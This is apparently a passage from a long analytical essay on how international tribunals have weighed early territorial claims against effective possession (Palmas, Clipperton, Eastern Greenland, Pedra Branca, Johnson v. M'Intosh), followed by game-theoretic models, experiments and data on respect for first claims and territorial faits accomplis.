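A defender of the rule could fairly answer that the scramble had begun before 1885 and had other causes, including trade and rivalry within Europe. The many conquests inside agreed spheres support this, because the conqueror there had little need to hurry ahead of a European rival. But this defence does not lessen the harm to the people who were conquered. Under Article 6 of the Berlin Act, the powers promised to watch over the "preservation of the native tribes" in the Congo basin and improve their lives, but Leopold's officials there used killing and hostage-taking to force people to collect rubber.

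Some lawyers directly defended the exclusion of Africans. John Westlake, a professor at Cambridge, argued in 1894 that a people had sovereignty in international law only if its government could protect Europeans living there much as they were protected at home. Vitoria had rejected that sort of reasoning in 1539, treating peaceful possession as enough to prove ownership. At Berlin, the American delegate John Kasson came closest to Vitoria's view, proposing that powers should need the voluntary consent of the inhabitants whose country they took. The other delegates had his remarks recorded in the minutes but left the two articles unchanged.

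## How courts have weighed early claims against possession

Spain's sixteenth-century claims came before an arbitrator in the 1920s because an American general, Leonard Wood, had visited the small island of Palmas, which the Dutch called Miangas. Spain had ceded the Philippines to the United States in the treaty of 1898, and Wood governed part of the south. When he landed on Palmas on 21 January 1906, he was surprised to see a Dutch flag on the beach and another on the boat that came out to meet him.

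The two governments exchanged letters for nineteen years and then agreed to let Max Huber decide. He ruled for the Netherlands in April 1928. Lawyers still usually start with his award when an early claim conflicts with later possession.

### Palmas: a sighting against a government

The American case rested mainly on discovery. A report of a Spanish expedition suggests that its crew saw the island in October 1526, but nobody has found a record of a landing. The American lawyers argued that the sighting had given Spain title to Palmas and that nothing had since ended that title, so they did not have to show that Spain had ever governed the island. But in April 1900 the US secretary of state had told Spain that if an island inside the treaty lines turned out to belong to Holland, the United States had gained no title to it.

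The United States asked Spain to search its archives. Spanish officials replied that Palmas had been theirs "at least by right", because it lay within the limits of Alexander VI's bull and of Spain's agreement with Portugal over the Moluccas. They had found no definite act of government there, and explained that the discoverers and later governors had not bothered with such an unimportant place. The agreement was poor support for their claim, because Palmas, at 126.6° east, is well inside the area that Spain promised to leave alone when it sold its Moluccan claim in 1529.

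Both sides accepted that a judge should assess an old event by the law of its time. So Huber began with the early sixteenth century and assumed, without endorsing it, the view that most helped the United States, which was that merely seeing new land then gave full sovereignty. The law of 1526 could decide whether Spain had acquired a right, but to keep that right, Spain had to meet the law's requirements as they changed. By the nineteenth century the law required effective occupation. Spain had done nothing on Palmas that met this requirement, so it had no sovereignty there to pass on in 1898.

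Huber then considered the view less favorable to Spain, that discovery had given it only an inchoate title. Spain had not occupied the island in the 372 years that followed. He held that even if the title had survived, it could not defeat another state's "continuous and peaceful display" of authority. By peaceful he meant peaceful in relation to other states.

Huber reasoned that sovereigns have duties as well as rights. A government that keeps other governments out of a place must protect their citizens there, which it cannot do if it is never present. He also compared states with landowners. A country with a full system of courts can protect an owner who never visits his field, but states have no such system above them.

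He allowed an exception that fits Tordesillas well. Neighbouring states may agree on a line through country that neither has explored, and each can then use the agreement to keep the other out. But when a state claims title against everyone, the judge should look at who has actually governed the territory.

The Dutch evidence had large gaps. From 1677 the Dutch East India Company made contracts with princes on Sangi, a larger island to the south-west, who held their lands as the company's vassals. In December 1700 a Dutch captain landed on what was very probably Palmas, where the people raised the company's flag and gave him a paper recording their allegiance to one of the princes. The next year the company issued criminal rules for that prince's lands, including the island. The rules suppressed vendettas and allowed only the company to impose the death penalty. In 1726 officials had to decide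 which of two princes ruled eighty people who had come from the island.

The written record then has almost nothing about Palmas for a century. When the senior Dutch official in the region visited in 1895, the islanders told him that no European had ever been there. Over the next three years, the Dutch gave the headman a coat of arms to display, sent a patrol ship twice, and collected a tax of one florin each from eighty-eight listed men.

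Huber thought this was enough for a small and distant island. He wrote for the Permanent Court of Arbitration that Dutch authority only had to exist in 1898 and to have lasted long enough for Spain to have had a fair chance of finding out. Spain had reserved its rights when it withdrew from the Moluccas in 1666, but neither it nor anyone else had protested about the islands since. Huber also rejected the argument that the United States should have the island because it was near the Philippines, and he distrusted the maps, several of which showed a neighbouring island that almost certainly did not exist. The 1648 treaty of Münster did not help the American claim, because it confirmed what Spain and the Dutch each possessed, and Huber did not count a sighting as possession.

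He added a fallback in case readers thought the Dutch evidence too weak. The two governments had told him to give the whole island to one of them, so he could not leave the dispute undecided. The flag, the coat of arms and the visits were at least the beginning of an occupation. They gave the Dutch an inchoate title stronger than one based on a sighting that Spain had not acted on for centuries.

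The American lawyer Philip Jessup objected, in the year of the award, that states would have to re-examine their titles every time the law changed and perhaps acquire their own land again. This is a fair criticism of how Huber worded the rule. In practice, the rule threatens few states beyond those that claim territory on paper without governing it, because a state that already governs a place will usually meet any new requirement without trying.

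Huber gave the islanders much less weight than the two governments. He held that the contracts with the princes were not treaties, because other states did not recognise the princes as members of the community of nations, but he used the contracts as evidence of how the Dutch ran their colony.

### Clipperton and the lieutenant's declaration

Three years later another arbitrator upheld France's claim to Clipperton, an uninhabited atoll about a thousand kilometres off Mexico, though France had done far less than the Dutch to support its claim. On 17 November 1858 a French naval lieutenant, Victor Le Coat de Kerwéguen, wrote a declaration aboard a merchant ship half a mile offshore, stating that the island belonged to Napoleon III and his heirs for ever. A few of the crew landed with difficulty, but they left no flag or marker. The French consulate in Honolulu informed the Hawaiian government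 and had the declaration printed in a local newspaper. Napoleon had approved a licence to dig the island's guano, but nobody used it, and France did nothing more there for decades.

In November 1897 a French warship found three men collecting guano on the island for a San Francisco company. They raised an American flag when they saw the ship, but the United States said it had no claim to the island. Mexico knew nothing of the French declaration and had heard, wrongly, that Britain wanted the island, so it sent a gunboat in December. The gunboat's crew replaced the American flag with a Mexican one and left two days after landing.

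France proposed arbitration over Clipperton Island, and Mexico proposed King Victor Emmanuel III of Italy as arbitrator, according to the 1909 agreement printed with the *Arbitral Award on the Subject of the Difference Relative to the Sovereignty* (1932). Mexico kept a garrison on the atoll for some years and then abandoned it. The king took more than two decades to rule, and Sellares (2021) describes his ruling as three pages long and barely more than telegraphic.

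The king ruled for France in January 1931. His reasoning, printed in French as *Sentence arbitrale au sujet du différend entre la France et le Mexique* (1933), begins with Mexico's main argument, that Spaniards had discovered Clipperton, the pope's bull had made it Spanish, and Mexico had inherited it. He found no proof that Spaniards had got there first. Even if they had, Mexico needed to show that Spain had actually used its right to add the island to its possessions, and Mexico could not. The island therefore belonged to nobody when the French arrived.

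He agreed with Mexico that a state must actually take possession. A state normally does this by setting up an organisation on the spot that can make others respect its rights, but he saw the organisation as only a means of taking possession. If a place is uninhabited and nobody contests it, the newcomer has it completely at its disposal from the first moment, so the occupation is already complete. France had never intended to give the island up, so its later neglect made no difference. Mexico could not rely on Article 35 of the Berlin Act either, because the Act came after the French declaration and Mexico had not signed it.

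The Clipperton award is hard to reconcile with Huber's view that a state must maintain its right. The editors of the German law journal that reprinted the award evidently thought so, since they added a footnote referring readers to the Palmas award instead of a detailed criticism. A partial answer is that Palmas had inhabitants and a rival state that governed them, while Clipperton had neither. But a strict follower of Huber would still have wanted France to do something to maintain its right between 1858 and 1897.

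### Eastern Greenland and Ihlen's promise

In June 1931 Norwegian hunters raised their flag on the east coast of Greenland. Norway's foreign minister first called this a private act, but on 10 July his government adopted it and proclaimed sovereignty over the coast between about 71.5° and 75.7° north. Within two days Denmark took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice at The Hague.

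Norway had a respectable case on possession. Norwegians had been visiting this coast in summer since 1889, and more recently they had spent winters there, built many cabins and run a wireless station. Danish hunting companies also had cabins there, but nearly all of Denmark's colonies were on the west coast. The only two on the east coast, founded in 1894 and 1925, were south of the area Norway claimed.

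In *Legal Status of Eastern Greenland* (1933), the Permanent Court of International Justice found for Denmark by twelve votes to two. The court required a state that relies on continued authority to show the will to act as sovereign and some actual exercise of that authority. It observed that earlier tribunals had often been "satisfied with very little" where the other side had no better claim, especially in thinly populated country. No state disputed Denmark's claim to Greenland until 1921, and none made a rival claim until 1931.

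The judges counted several acts by Danish kings and ministers:

- From 1740, royal laws forbade anyone to rob or attack Greenlanders anywhere in Greenland, and from 1758 the trade monopoly also applied outside the colonies.
- In 1863 Denmark gave an Englishman, J. W. Tayler, the sole right to trade and mine on the east coast, although he never managed to set up a station.
- In 1905 it reserved fishing within three miles of the whole coast for Danish subjects.
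- In a long series of trade treaties, other states agreed that the terms would not apply to Greenland.

Much of this was also done on paper, but it differed from a papal grant because a government made rules for a place over a long period and other governments went along with them.

Denmark also had a promise from Norway. In July 1919 the Danish minister in Norway told the Norwegian foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, that Denmark would not oppose Norway's claim to the Arctic islands of Spitsbergen. He hoped that Norway would likewise not make trouble over Danish sovereignty in the whole of Greenland. Eight days later Ihlen told him that it would not, and recorded the reply in a note. By 1921 Norway had realised that Denmark meant to extend its trade monopoly to the hunting grounds, and it refused to confirm the promise in writing. The judges held that Ihlen had not recognised Denmark as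 already sovereign, but that his promise still bound Norway not to occupy any part of Greenland.

Norway would have lost the case even if the judges had thought Danish rule too limited, because they also found Norway bound by Ihlen's promise and by older undertakings. The case is therefore weaker evidence than it looks of how little occupation a polar region needs, although lawyers often cite it for that.

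In letters sent between 1915 and 1921, Denmark had asked several powers to accept an extension of its sovereignty to all of Greenland, which suggested that it did not already have sovereignty over the whole island. The majority admitted that this phrase was very difficult to reconcile with Denmark's case, but read the letters as a whole and accepted Denmark's explanation. The Italian judge Dionisio Anzilotti dissented, noting that Denmark had claimed existing sovereignty only when it needed to resist a demand, such as Britain's for first refusal if Denmark ever sold the island. Janice Cavell, a historian at Canada's foreign ministry, says new documents suggest that he was right about the history, although she thinks the judgment can stand on other grounds.

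### An inherited line in West Africa

Burkina Faso and Mali were neighbouring French colonies until 1960. They fought over a dry strip of their border in 1974 and again in December 1985, when the dispute was already before the International Court of Justice.

The five judges who decided the International Court of Justice's *Frontier Dispute* (1986) relied on *uti possidetis* in its modern sense, under which each new state inherits the administrative borders that existed at independence. African heads of state had pledged in 1964 to respect "the frontiers existing on their achievement of national independence", in a resolution quoted in Quimbee's *Frontier Dispute Case (Burkina Faso/Mali)*. Portugal had used the principle differently in 1750, to keep land that its people had taken across a treaty line.

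The judges said that land belongs to the state on whose side of the inherited line it lies, even if the neighbour has been administering it. A state's administration of land on its own side merely confirms its title. Evidence of who ran the villages matters only if there was no legal line or the documents leave its course unclear. The French records were patchy, so the line was unclear in places. At one of them, the judges divided a pool called Soum equally between the two countries.

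So a line on paper can override control on the ground. Unlike the Tordesillas line, though, this one ran through territory that France had governed on both sides, and both states had accepted the rule that made it binding. African governments had a practical reason to accept the rule, since almost any of them could have lost land if borders could be challenged. The rule also gave legal force to colonial boundaries that Africans had little or no say in drawing.

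Burkina Faso also hoped to repeat Denmark's success with Ihlen. In 1975 Mali's president had told a journalist that his country would accept a mediation commission's decision even if it put the frontier through Bamako, the capital. The judges did not believe he had meant to bind his country.

### The letter about Pedra Branca

Pedra Branca is a granite rock, about as long as a football pitch, at the eastern entrance to the Singapore Strait. In 2008 the International Court of Justice decided whether it belonged to Malaysia or Singapore. The judges agreed with Malaysia about the early history. The sultans of Johor, now a Malaysian state, had held the islands in the strait for centuries. The sea people who fished around the rock were the sultans' subjects, and no one else had claimed it.

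Britain, which ruled Singapore, built a lighthouse on the rock in the 1850s. This proved little by itself, because a state can run a lighthouse on another state's territory. In 1953 Singapore's colonial secretary wrote to ask about the rock's status, and Johor's acting state secretary replied that his government did not claim ownership. After that, Singapore investigated shipwrecks in the waters around the rock, made Malaysian officials ask permission to visit, and installed military communications equipment there. Malaysia did not object, and its official maps from 1962 to 1975 marked the rock as Singapore's. Malaysia first published a map claiming the rock in 1979, and Singapore protested in 1980.

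The judges held, by twelve votes to four, that sovereignty had passed to Singapore by 1980. They treated Malaysia's silence as acquiescence because a state that still thought itself sovereign would have responded to Singapore's acts. Two of the dissenting judges thought those acts had been too minor for the silence to mean consent.

Middle Rocks, a pair of rocks about a kilometre away, had the same original owner. The court left them with Malaysia because Singapore had done nothing there that called for a reply. The old title passed to Singapore only where Singapore had acted against it.

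This is consistent with Huber's ruling that a state cannot lose territory by staying silent about other states' treaties. Malaysia had stayed silent about another government's officials on the rock itself, after Johor had given up any claim to own it in a letter.

### Discovery in an American court

In all these cases, the judges were settling disputes between two states. Claims based on discovery were much more successful in the claimant's own courts. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, decided by the US Supreme Court in 1823, one side traced its ownership to private purchases from the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations in 1773 and 1775. The other side, William M'Intosh, had bought his land from the United States in 1818.

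Chief Justice John Marshall, writing for a unanimous court, ruled for M'Intosh. He traced England's claim to John Cabot's voyage for Henry VII. He held that discovery gave a European government the sole right among Europeans to acquire the land from its inhabitants, and that actual possession could then complete its title. The United States had inherited that right from Britain. The inhabitants could continue living on the land but could sell it only to the government, so the private buyers had no title that an American court could enforce.

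Marshall conceded that it might seem "extravagant" to turn the discovery of an inhabited country into a conquest, but he wrote that once a nation had settled a country on that basis, its courts could not question the principle. Neither the Illinois nor the Piankeshaw was a party to the case. The legal historian Eric Kades later mapped the litigants' tracts and found that they did not overlap, which suggests that the two sides had arranged the lawsuit to get a ruling.

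Johnson v. M'Intosh is the clearest example here of judges enforcing an early claim against the people in possession. By 1823, however, the United States had soldiers, settlers and land offices in the region, and Marshall was giving a legal justification for control they had already largely established. The American government relied on discovery again a century later in the Palmas case, but lost before a neutral arbitrator when it had no one on the island.

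On 30 March 2023 two Vatican departments repudiated the doctrine of discovery. They stated that the fifteenth-century papal bulls had not adequately reflected the equal dignity and rights of indigenous peoples, and that the Church had never regarded the bulls as expressions of the Catholic faith. The statement did not change who owns land in the United States. Marshall had based his ruling on what European governments did, not on the popes' authority to permit it, and American courts still cite it.

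### How much occupation is enough

In a dispute between two states, judges usually start with anything that binds both, such as an inherited border or a minister's promise, because it can settle the case regardless of who possesses the territory. If there is nothing like that, they identify the date when the dispute became definite, which lawyers call the critical date, and examine what each government had done by then, giving little weight to later acts.

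The amount of government a state must show depends on the place and on whether other states claim it. A published declaration may be enough for an empty atoll that nobody else wants, and laws and licences may be enough for a frozen coast. A judge will expect officials, taxes or courts, at least now and then, on an island where people live. The standard rises if a rival is also governing there, because the judge must then compare two records, and a protest or a long silence can decide which one prevails.

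In an invented case, an officer from Arden lands on a cold, empty island in 1820, reads a proclamation and has it printed in the official gazette. Arden sends nobody else for 90 years. From 1890, sealers from another country, Brava, spend their summers there. Brava starts licensing them in 1902 and fines one in 1906. Arden finds out in 1908 and protests at once, then sends a warship to put up a flag in 1910.

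Arden probably wins. If the king of Italy was right about Clipperton, Arden had full title from 1820 and did not lose it by neglect. Brava can point only to six years of government, which gave Arden little time to notice. The warship adds almost nothing, because the dispute was already two years old when it arrived. But a judge who followed Huber strictly might hold that Arden's title had lapsed during the nineteenth century and award the island to Brava based on a few licences and a fine.

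Small changes would alter the result. If three hundred people had lived on the island, the 1820 proclamation would have counted for very little and Brava would probably win, unless the inhabitants had their own government that a modern court would recognise. If Arden had found out in 1908 but said nothing until 1950, while Brava built a weather station and a post office, Arden would probably lose, as Malaysia did. And if Arden's foreign minister had told Brava in 1904 that he would make no difficulties, what either country did on the island might not matter.

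### Which disputes reach a judge

How often possession wins in court doesn't show how often it wins elsewhere, because governments seldom spend money on lawyers for a hopeless claim. Judges therefore see mostly close cases, usually over places that both sides are willing to risk losing. In 1919, for example, the American secretary of war thought Palmas had relatively little military or commercial worth. Greenland is a partial exception, because Denmark and Norway had both accepted the court's authority in advance, so Denmark could sue without asking Norway to agree.

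The losing states obeyed these rulings, but obeying was easy because none of the rulings required a government to hand over a city or withdraw an army. Mexican newspapers campaigned against accepting the loss of Clipperton, according to the 1933 press report *Pacific Isle Award*, but by then Mexico had no garrison there to bring home. The United States had nobody on Palmas, and Norway had some hunters and two men with police powers in Eastern Greenland.

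Rulings also come late. The final decision came twenty-two years after Wood's visit to Palmas, thirty-three years after the Mexican gunboat reached Clipperton, and twenty-eight years after Singapore's protest over Pedra Branca. In the meantime, the side in possession could keep using the place.

The delay also affects the evidence. Dutch officials were taxing Palmas before they knew anyone would dispute it, so their tax lists are fair evidence that they governed the island. Governments have since read Huber's award and know which acts persuade judges. When a coastguard now patrols a disputed rock or a ministry licenses fishing around it, this may reflect legal advice as much as real control.

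## Models, experiments and data on respect for first claims

Governments that respect a rival's claim usually do so without a court order. No court could have made Castile give up Brazil in 1500. Economists, biologists and psychologists have tried to explain why people, and some animals, often let the first claimant keep what it has. The usual explanation is that both sides can lose more in a fight than the thing is worth. Both then gain from any clear rule about who should back down, such as one that favors whoever was there first.

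### Focal points

In the 1950s the American economist Thomas Schelling asked some people to imagine that they had to meet somebody in New York City but had no way to agree on a place or time. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Many other places would have worked as well, but people chose the booth because they expected the other person to choose it. Schelling called a choice like this a focal point.

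Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) argues that focal points also matter between enemies. Two armies may both stop at a river, although each would like a line a little further forward, because once one crosses, neither can guess where the other will stop. The line can be arbitrary as long as both sides can see it. Spain and Portugal could not locate the focal line they agreed on at Tordesillas.

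Being first often makes a good focal point, since only one claimant can be first and the others can usually tell who it was. It works less well when rivals disagree about what counts as being first. In 1559 Spain's negotiators relied on discovery, while the French would respect only the places Spain and Portugal actually held. Either rule might have kept their ships apart if both sides had adopted it.

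### The hawk–dove game

The biologist John Maynard Smith and his colleagues developed the hawk–dove game in the 1970s to explain why animals often settle contests without serious injury. Two players meet over a prize worth V. A hawk fights for the prize. A dove leaves all of it to a hawk but shares it with another dove. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning and the loser suffers harm equal to C, so each can expect (V − C)/2.

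Maynard Smith added a strategy he called "bourgeois", which is to fight when you own the prize and yield when you are the intruder. Two bourgeois players never fight, because only one of them can be the owner. If each is the owner half the time, each earns V/2 on average.

Suppose a single hawk joins a population of bourgeois players. In half its contests the other player owns the prize and fights, which gives the hawk (V − C)/2. In the other half the hawk is the owner, the other player yields, and the hawk gets V. Its average is:

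½ × (V − C)/2 + ½ × V = (3V − C)/4

The convention resists the hawk if V/2 is greater than (3V − C)/4. Multiplying both sides by four gives 2V > 3V − C, which simplifies to C > V. Respect for owners therefore survives only if the harm from losing a fight (C) is greater than the value of the prize (V).

With a prize of 4 and a cost of 6, bourgeois players earn 2 each and the hawk earns 1.5, so it would do better to adopt the convention. With a prize of 10 and the same cost, bourgeois players earn 5 and the hawk earns 6. Others then copy the hawk, and once everyone is a hawk, they earn 2 each. They would all be better off under the convention, but a single player who went back to it would earn only 1.

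So a convention can collapse just because the prize becomes more valuable or the losses from fighting shrink, even if no one changes their mind about who owns what. Advanced AI might bring about either change.

The calculation assumes that owners will fight. With a prize of 4 and a penalty of 6 for losing the fight, an intruder who attacks an owner certain to resist loses 1 on average. But if the chance that the owner will back down is better than one in five, the intruder gains on average by attacking. The English took this kind of risk at Jamestown in 1607, and Spain never attacked the colony.

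The two players in the game are also equally strong, but rivals over territory seldom are. Marchand held Fashoda in 1898, but France ordered him to withdraw because it expected to lose a war with Britain.

Another assumption is that players care about how much they earn, not about beating their opponent. In the first example, the hawk averages 1.5 against bourgeois players, who average −0.5 against it. *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics* models players who copy an opponent who has just done better. In its version of the game, where nobody owns the prize beforehand, all the players end up as hawks. Governments that mostly worry about falling behind a rival may behave more like these players than like Maynard Smith's.

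### Why the rule favours owners

The basic game does not explain why the owner should win. The opposite convention, under which owners yield and intruders fight, avoids just as many fights. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* notes that it is equally stable in theory but almost nonexistent in nature. *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law* (Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti, 2020) cites a survey of research on animal contests that found 84 species favouring owners and one favouring intruders.

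Respect for first claims has several possible explanations. Under the reverse rule, each new owner has to give the thing up to the next arrival, so nobody keeps anything long enough to use it. Holding a place may also give an advantage in fighting for it. Eswaran and Neary propose that evolution has led people to value a thing more once they possess it or have produced it, so they put more effort into keeping it than an outsider puts into taking it. Owners have also often put resources into settling in, and would have to do so again elsewhere.

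The last two reasons favour a claimant who has built something. They give little support to a king whose claim is only a line on a chart, because he has built nothing there to lose and has never depended on the land.

The best-known evidence that animals respect first claims is weaker than it once looked. Male speckled wood butterflies defend patches of sunlight on the forest floor. In a field experiment, a researcher netted an owner, waited for another male to move in and released the first. The new occupant always won the contest between them. According to *Game theory in biology*, later observations did not confirm this, because owners who left for a while typically came back and recaptured their patch.

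*Ownership and trade from evolutionary games* (Yee, 2003) recounts another butterfly experiment, which the original researcher never published. Two males that had each been treated as the owner of the same place fought for a long time and were injured. Spain and Portugal were in a similar position in the Moluccas, where each defined "finding" in a way that made it the owner.

### What it costs to be first

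If being first brings a reward, people will spend money to be first. *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* (Lueck, 1995) models how this spending can destroy the value of what they are racing for.

In an invented case, an island will be worth 100 to whoever holds it in ten years, when ships can reach it cheaply. A country that settles it earlier must spend 10 on supplies for each year it waits. A country with no rivals would settle in year ten and gain the full 100. If two equally capable countries want the island, each has a reason to settle a year before the other, until one settles ten years early and spends the island's full value on supplies.

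The race wastes less if the countries have different costs. If waiting costs the second country 20 a year, it cannot profit by going more than five years early. The first can therefore go five years early, spend 50 and keep the other 50. Lueck argues that the law tends to limit races by granting rights when claimants differ most, because the weaker ones then have no reason to compete.

Lueck also distinguishes a claim to a whole resource from a claim to what someone takes out of it. A fisherman who owns a whole fishing ground has a reason to leave some fish for next year, but one who owns only the fish he catches has to catch them before others do. In the second case, the waste comes from overfishing and not from a race to arrive first.

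The stage at which a claim starts to count affects who wins and how much competitors waste. *Right on Time* (Oliar and Stern, 2019) compares rules for land and objects with those for patents, copyrights and trademarks, and finds the same trade-off in all of them. Awarding rights early may give them to someone who cannot make good use of them, while awarding them late prolongs the contest, which can waste resources or deter people from trying.

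On the invented island, a rule that rewarded the first sighting would start a race between ships instead of settlers. The race would end quickly and cost less, but the winner might have no settlers to send and could still shut out a country that did. The papal grants had an extreme form of this fault, since they awarded land before anyone had seen it. They also moved some of the competition to Rome, where kings sent embassies to win over the pope. The later rule of effective occupation tied a claim to use of the land, but it encouraged races like the one to Nikki in 1894.

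One compromise is to give the first claimant a right that depends on continued use. Leonard and Libecap study river water in the western United States, where 18 states give priority to whoever first drew the water. Users generally keep their rights by putting the water to beneficial use. This resembles an inchoate title with a duty to occupy, except that a state government enforces it.

Haddock argues in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* that the attractions of first possession may be illusory. Any rule that ranks claimants on a single scale would pick out one owner, which is why supporters like first possession. An auction would do this too, and the money would go to a seller instead of being spent on premature voyages. Haddock's objection is good where somebody can run the auction. But in 1494 nobody had the authority to sell the Americas, although the pope came closest to claiming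 it.

### Experiments with students

*The Territorial Foundations of Human Property* (DeScioli and Wilson, 2011) reports an experiment in which groups of ten people controlled characters in a virtual world. They could gather food, which they later exchanged for real money, or fight one another for it. The food was spread evenly across the landscape in one version and concentrated in rich patches in the other.

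Where food was in patches, the character who arrived first was more likely to win a contest. Where food was spread evenly, costly fights were rare and arriving first gave no such advantage. Nobody had told the players to respect first arrivals, so they seem to have applied the convention only when it solved a problem. Europeans behaved a little like this overseas. Spain left most of the St Lawrence to the French with little struggle, and the bitterest arguments over who had come first concerned places such as the Moluccas, where wealth was concentrated.

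The experiment by Fabbri and colleagues was closer to the hawk–dove game. They recruited 474 people, mostly students at a university in Rome, and divided them into groups of six. In each of 30 rounds, players met a randomly chosen member of their group and contested 50 tokens, worth one euro. If both fought, each lost 25 tokens on average, because a fight cost 100. The instructions never mentioned property or owners.

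The researchers varied how one player in a pair came to hold the tokens before the contest. In one version, the computer assigned them at random. In others, players won them in a treasure hunt or by moving on-screen sliders faster than their opponent. For comparison, some pairs had no holder, and the computer only labelled one player red and the other blue.

Colours did not work as well as possession, although in theory they should have, since "red wins" is a clear rule. The researchers' estimates imply that a typical player with a random colour chose to fight about half the time, whichever colour it was. Typical holders who had earned their tokens with the sliders fought roughly seven times in ten, and the intruders who faced them fought about three times in ten. When the tokens were random gifts, the pattern was the same but weaker. No version with possession led players to favour intruders.

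This is good evidence that people find possession a more natural signal than an arbitrary label, particularly if the holder worked for it. But even in the most favourable version, intruders challenged the holder in about three contests out of ten. The prize was always half the cost of a fight, so the experiment tested only conditions in which the convention should survive. It cannot show how quickly respect breaks down when the prize exceeds the cost.

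An outsider's suggestion can also influence players. The legal scholars Richard McAdams and Janice Nadler had a third party with no enforcement power recommend one of the two peaceful outcomes in a hawk–dove game, and players tended to follow the recommendation. Pope Alexander VI had a somewhat similar role in the fifteenth century, but John II of Portugal knew that he was a Spaniard. The players in the laboratory had no reason to think that the third party favoured their opponent.

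Bart Wilson, who worked on the virtual-world experiment, has since studied how groups talk about property. Chapman University's *Research article describing ‘Whalers Rule of Capture’ wins top award* (2012) describes an experiment in which students hunted circles on a screen, as nineteenth-century whalers had hunted whales in shared waters. Whalers' customs for deciding when a whale belonged to a ship varied by species. In the experiment, changing the type of prey produced different rules only when the members of a group were inclined to treat one another decently.

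Wilson (2015), in *Further Towards a Theory of the Emergence of Property*, uses conversations from this and other experiments to argue that people sense what is right before they have a rule, and state the rule only when someone breaks it. Some groups of strangers, but not all, developed a shared idea of "mine" and "yours". If Wilson is right, calculations of losses and gains explain only part of why people respect claims. The French and the Spanish had little shared sense of what was right in the Caribbean, where they treated each other as enemies even in years when they were officially at peace.

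### Children and the island

In *First Arrival and Collective Land Ownership*, Verkuyten, Sierksma and Martinovic (2015) had Dutch children aged nine to twelve read a picture story about an island and two groups, one in bowler hats and one in pointed caps. The group in bowler hats always arrived first. The children then said which group the island belonged to most.

| What happened in the story | Children | First group owns it more | Both own it equally |
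|---|---|---|---|
| The first group was on the island, then the second | 272 | 28.5% | 69.6% |
| The first group lived there, then the second | 99 | 39% | 58% |
| The first group lived there, and the second replaced or joined it | 147 | 58.8% | 39.9% |
| The first group lived there for a short or long time, and the second joined it | 149 | 53% | 45% |

Hardly any children favoured the later group. How long the first group had lived there alone made no clear difference. Max Huber, by contrast, gave very little weight to sighting land without governing it.

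The rise in support for the first group from 28.5% to 39% is doubtful evidence that living on the island counts for more than just being there, though the researchers think it may. The two figures come from different samples of children, and such samples can differ by more than ten points even when the story is the same. About half the children in the third experiment read the same story as those in the second, and the third experiment's two versions produced similar answers, yet support for the first group was about 20 points higher in the third.

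The most common answer in two of the four experiments was that both groups owned the island equally. Children seem to see being first as a reason for a larger share, but many do not think it entitles a group to keep others out. These opinions are also about strangers in a cartoon, and people may be less generous when the island is theirs.

### Old borders in Europe

Historical data can show how claims affect governments, which have much more at stake. In *The Historical Origins of Territorial Disputes*, the political scientists Scott Abramson and David Carter (2016) divided the map of Europe into small squares and recorded where political boundaries had run in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. They then checked which squares states had claimed from one another after 1815. Squares with an old boundary were more likely to be claimed, and comparing pairs of states instead of squares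 gave very similar results.

So an old border can matter long after the government that drew it has gone. This supports the focal point idea, since a leader who wants more land could demand almost any amount, and an old border gives an obvious place to stop. Carter (2017), in *History as a double-edged sword*, adds that such borders make a claim easier to justify.

But the old lines did not keep rivals out. They gave later governments something to demand, somewhat as the Zaragoza line did for Portugal in 1750. Fang and Li (2019), in *Historical Ownership and Territorial Disputes*, ran a survey experiment in China. People who read that China had once owned a disputed territory were more likely to say that it must recover all of the territory, and this made them less willing to support negotiation. So even if a clear line helps two governments reach a bargain, a memory of ownership can stop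 their citizens from accepting it.

Abramson and Carter show in *Systemic Instability and the Emergence of Border Disputes* that states made most territorial claims in Europe when the region's great powers were in crisis, as in 1848 and 1870. A government may leave a neighbour's land alone for decades because a stronger power would punish a claim, then assert a historic right to the land once that power is distracted.

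Kikuta (2026), in *Claimability in International Relations*, finds that oil discoveries affect conflict between states only where their territorial claims overlap. Governments apparently do not invent claims to every valuable place, but an oil discovery can make an old claim dangerous.

### Taking land and daring the owner to fight

In a fait accompli, a state quickly seizes a small area and leaves the other side to choose between accepting the loss and starting a war. In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion*, the political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 such seizures between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 cases in which a public threat made a state hand over territory.

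According to the US Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, Altman's data include 65 limited land grabs since 1945. Its main example is Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, in which Ukraine lost about 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and most of its navy, with one Ukrainian casualty.

Altman extends the argument in a book, *Taking Territory*. Its main finding, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), is that states that wanted territory before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area, but since then they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid war. The book draws on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to the bookseller Sanctum Books.

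The hawk–dove arithmetic helps to explain this pattern, which seems at first to contradict the bourgeois convention because the intruder attacks and the owner often gives way. A state that takes only a small piece of land keeps the value of the prize well below the losses from a war. Once its troops are in place, it is the possessor, so the convention protects it and the previous owner has to start the fight.

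### First claimant or current holder

In most of the experiments, the first person to hold a thing still held it when a rival arrived, so respect for the first claimant and respect for the current holder would have produced the same behaviour. In Altman's cases the first claimant and the current holder are different parties, and the current holder often wins, at least for small areas. Along the borders Abramson and Carter studied, the first claimant's right survived as a grievance, sometimes for more than a century. Both patterns fit the treaties of 1648 and 1670, in which Spain let the Dutch and the English keep what they held but could bargain with its older claims.

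These experiments apply even less to a claim to a place nobody has reached, because the claimant does not possess it. None of them included a player who announced a right to tokens that nobody yet held, or a group that claimed the children's island from across the sea. The nearest equivalent is the random colour label, which distinguished one player without giving them the tokens, and players mostly ignored it. Players most respected possession that someone had worked for, which suggests that an expedition or a settlement would count for more than a proclamation. That is a guess about governments, based on Italian students who were playing for a euro and had all grown up in a country where the police protect property.

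The European data are limited in a different way. The old boundaries had separated people who paid taxes to different rulers, and villagers could remember them and archives could hold records of them. The Tordesillas line had no such history in Brazil. The seizures in Altman's data begin in 1918, when governments already held or claimed nearly all the habitable land on earth, so they show how states take territory from a holder but provide little evidence of how states would divide an empty place.

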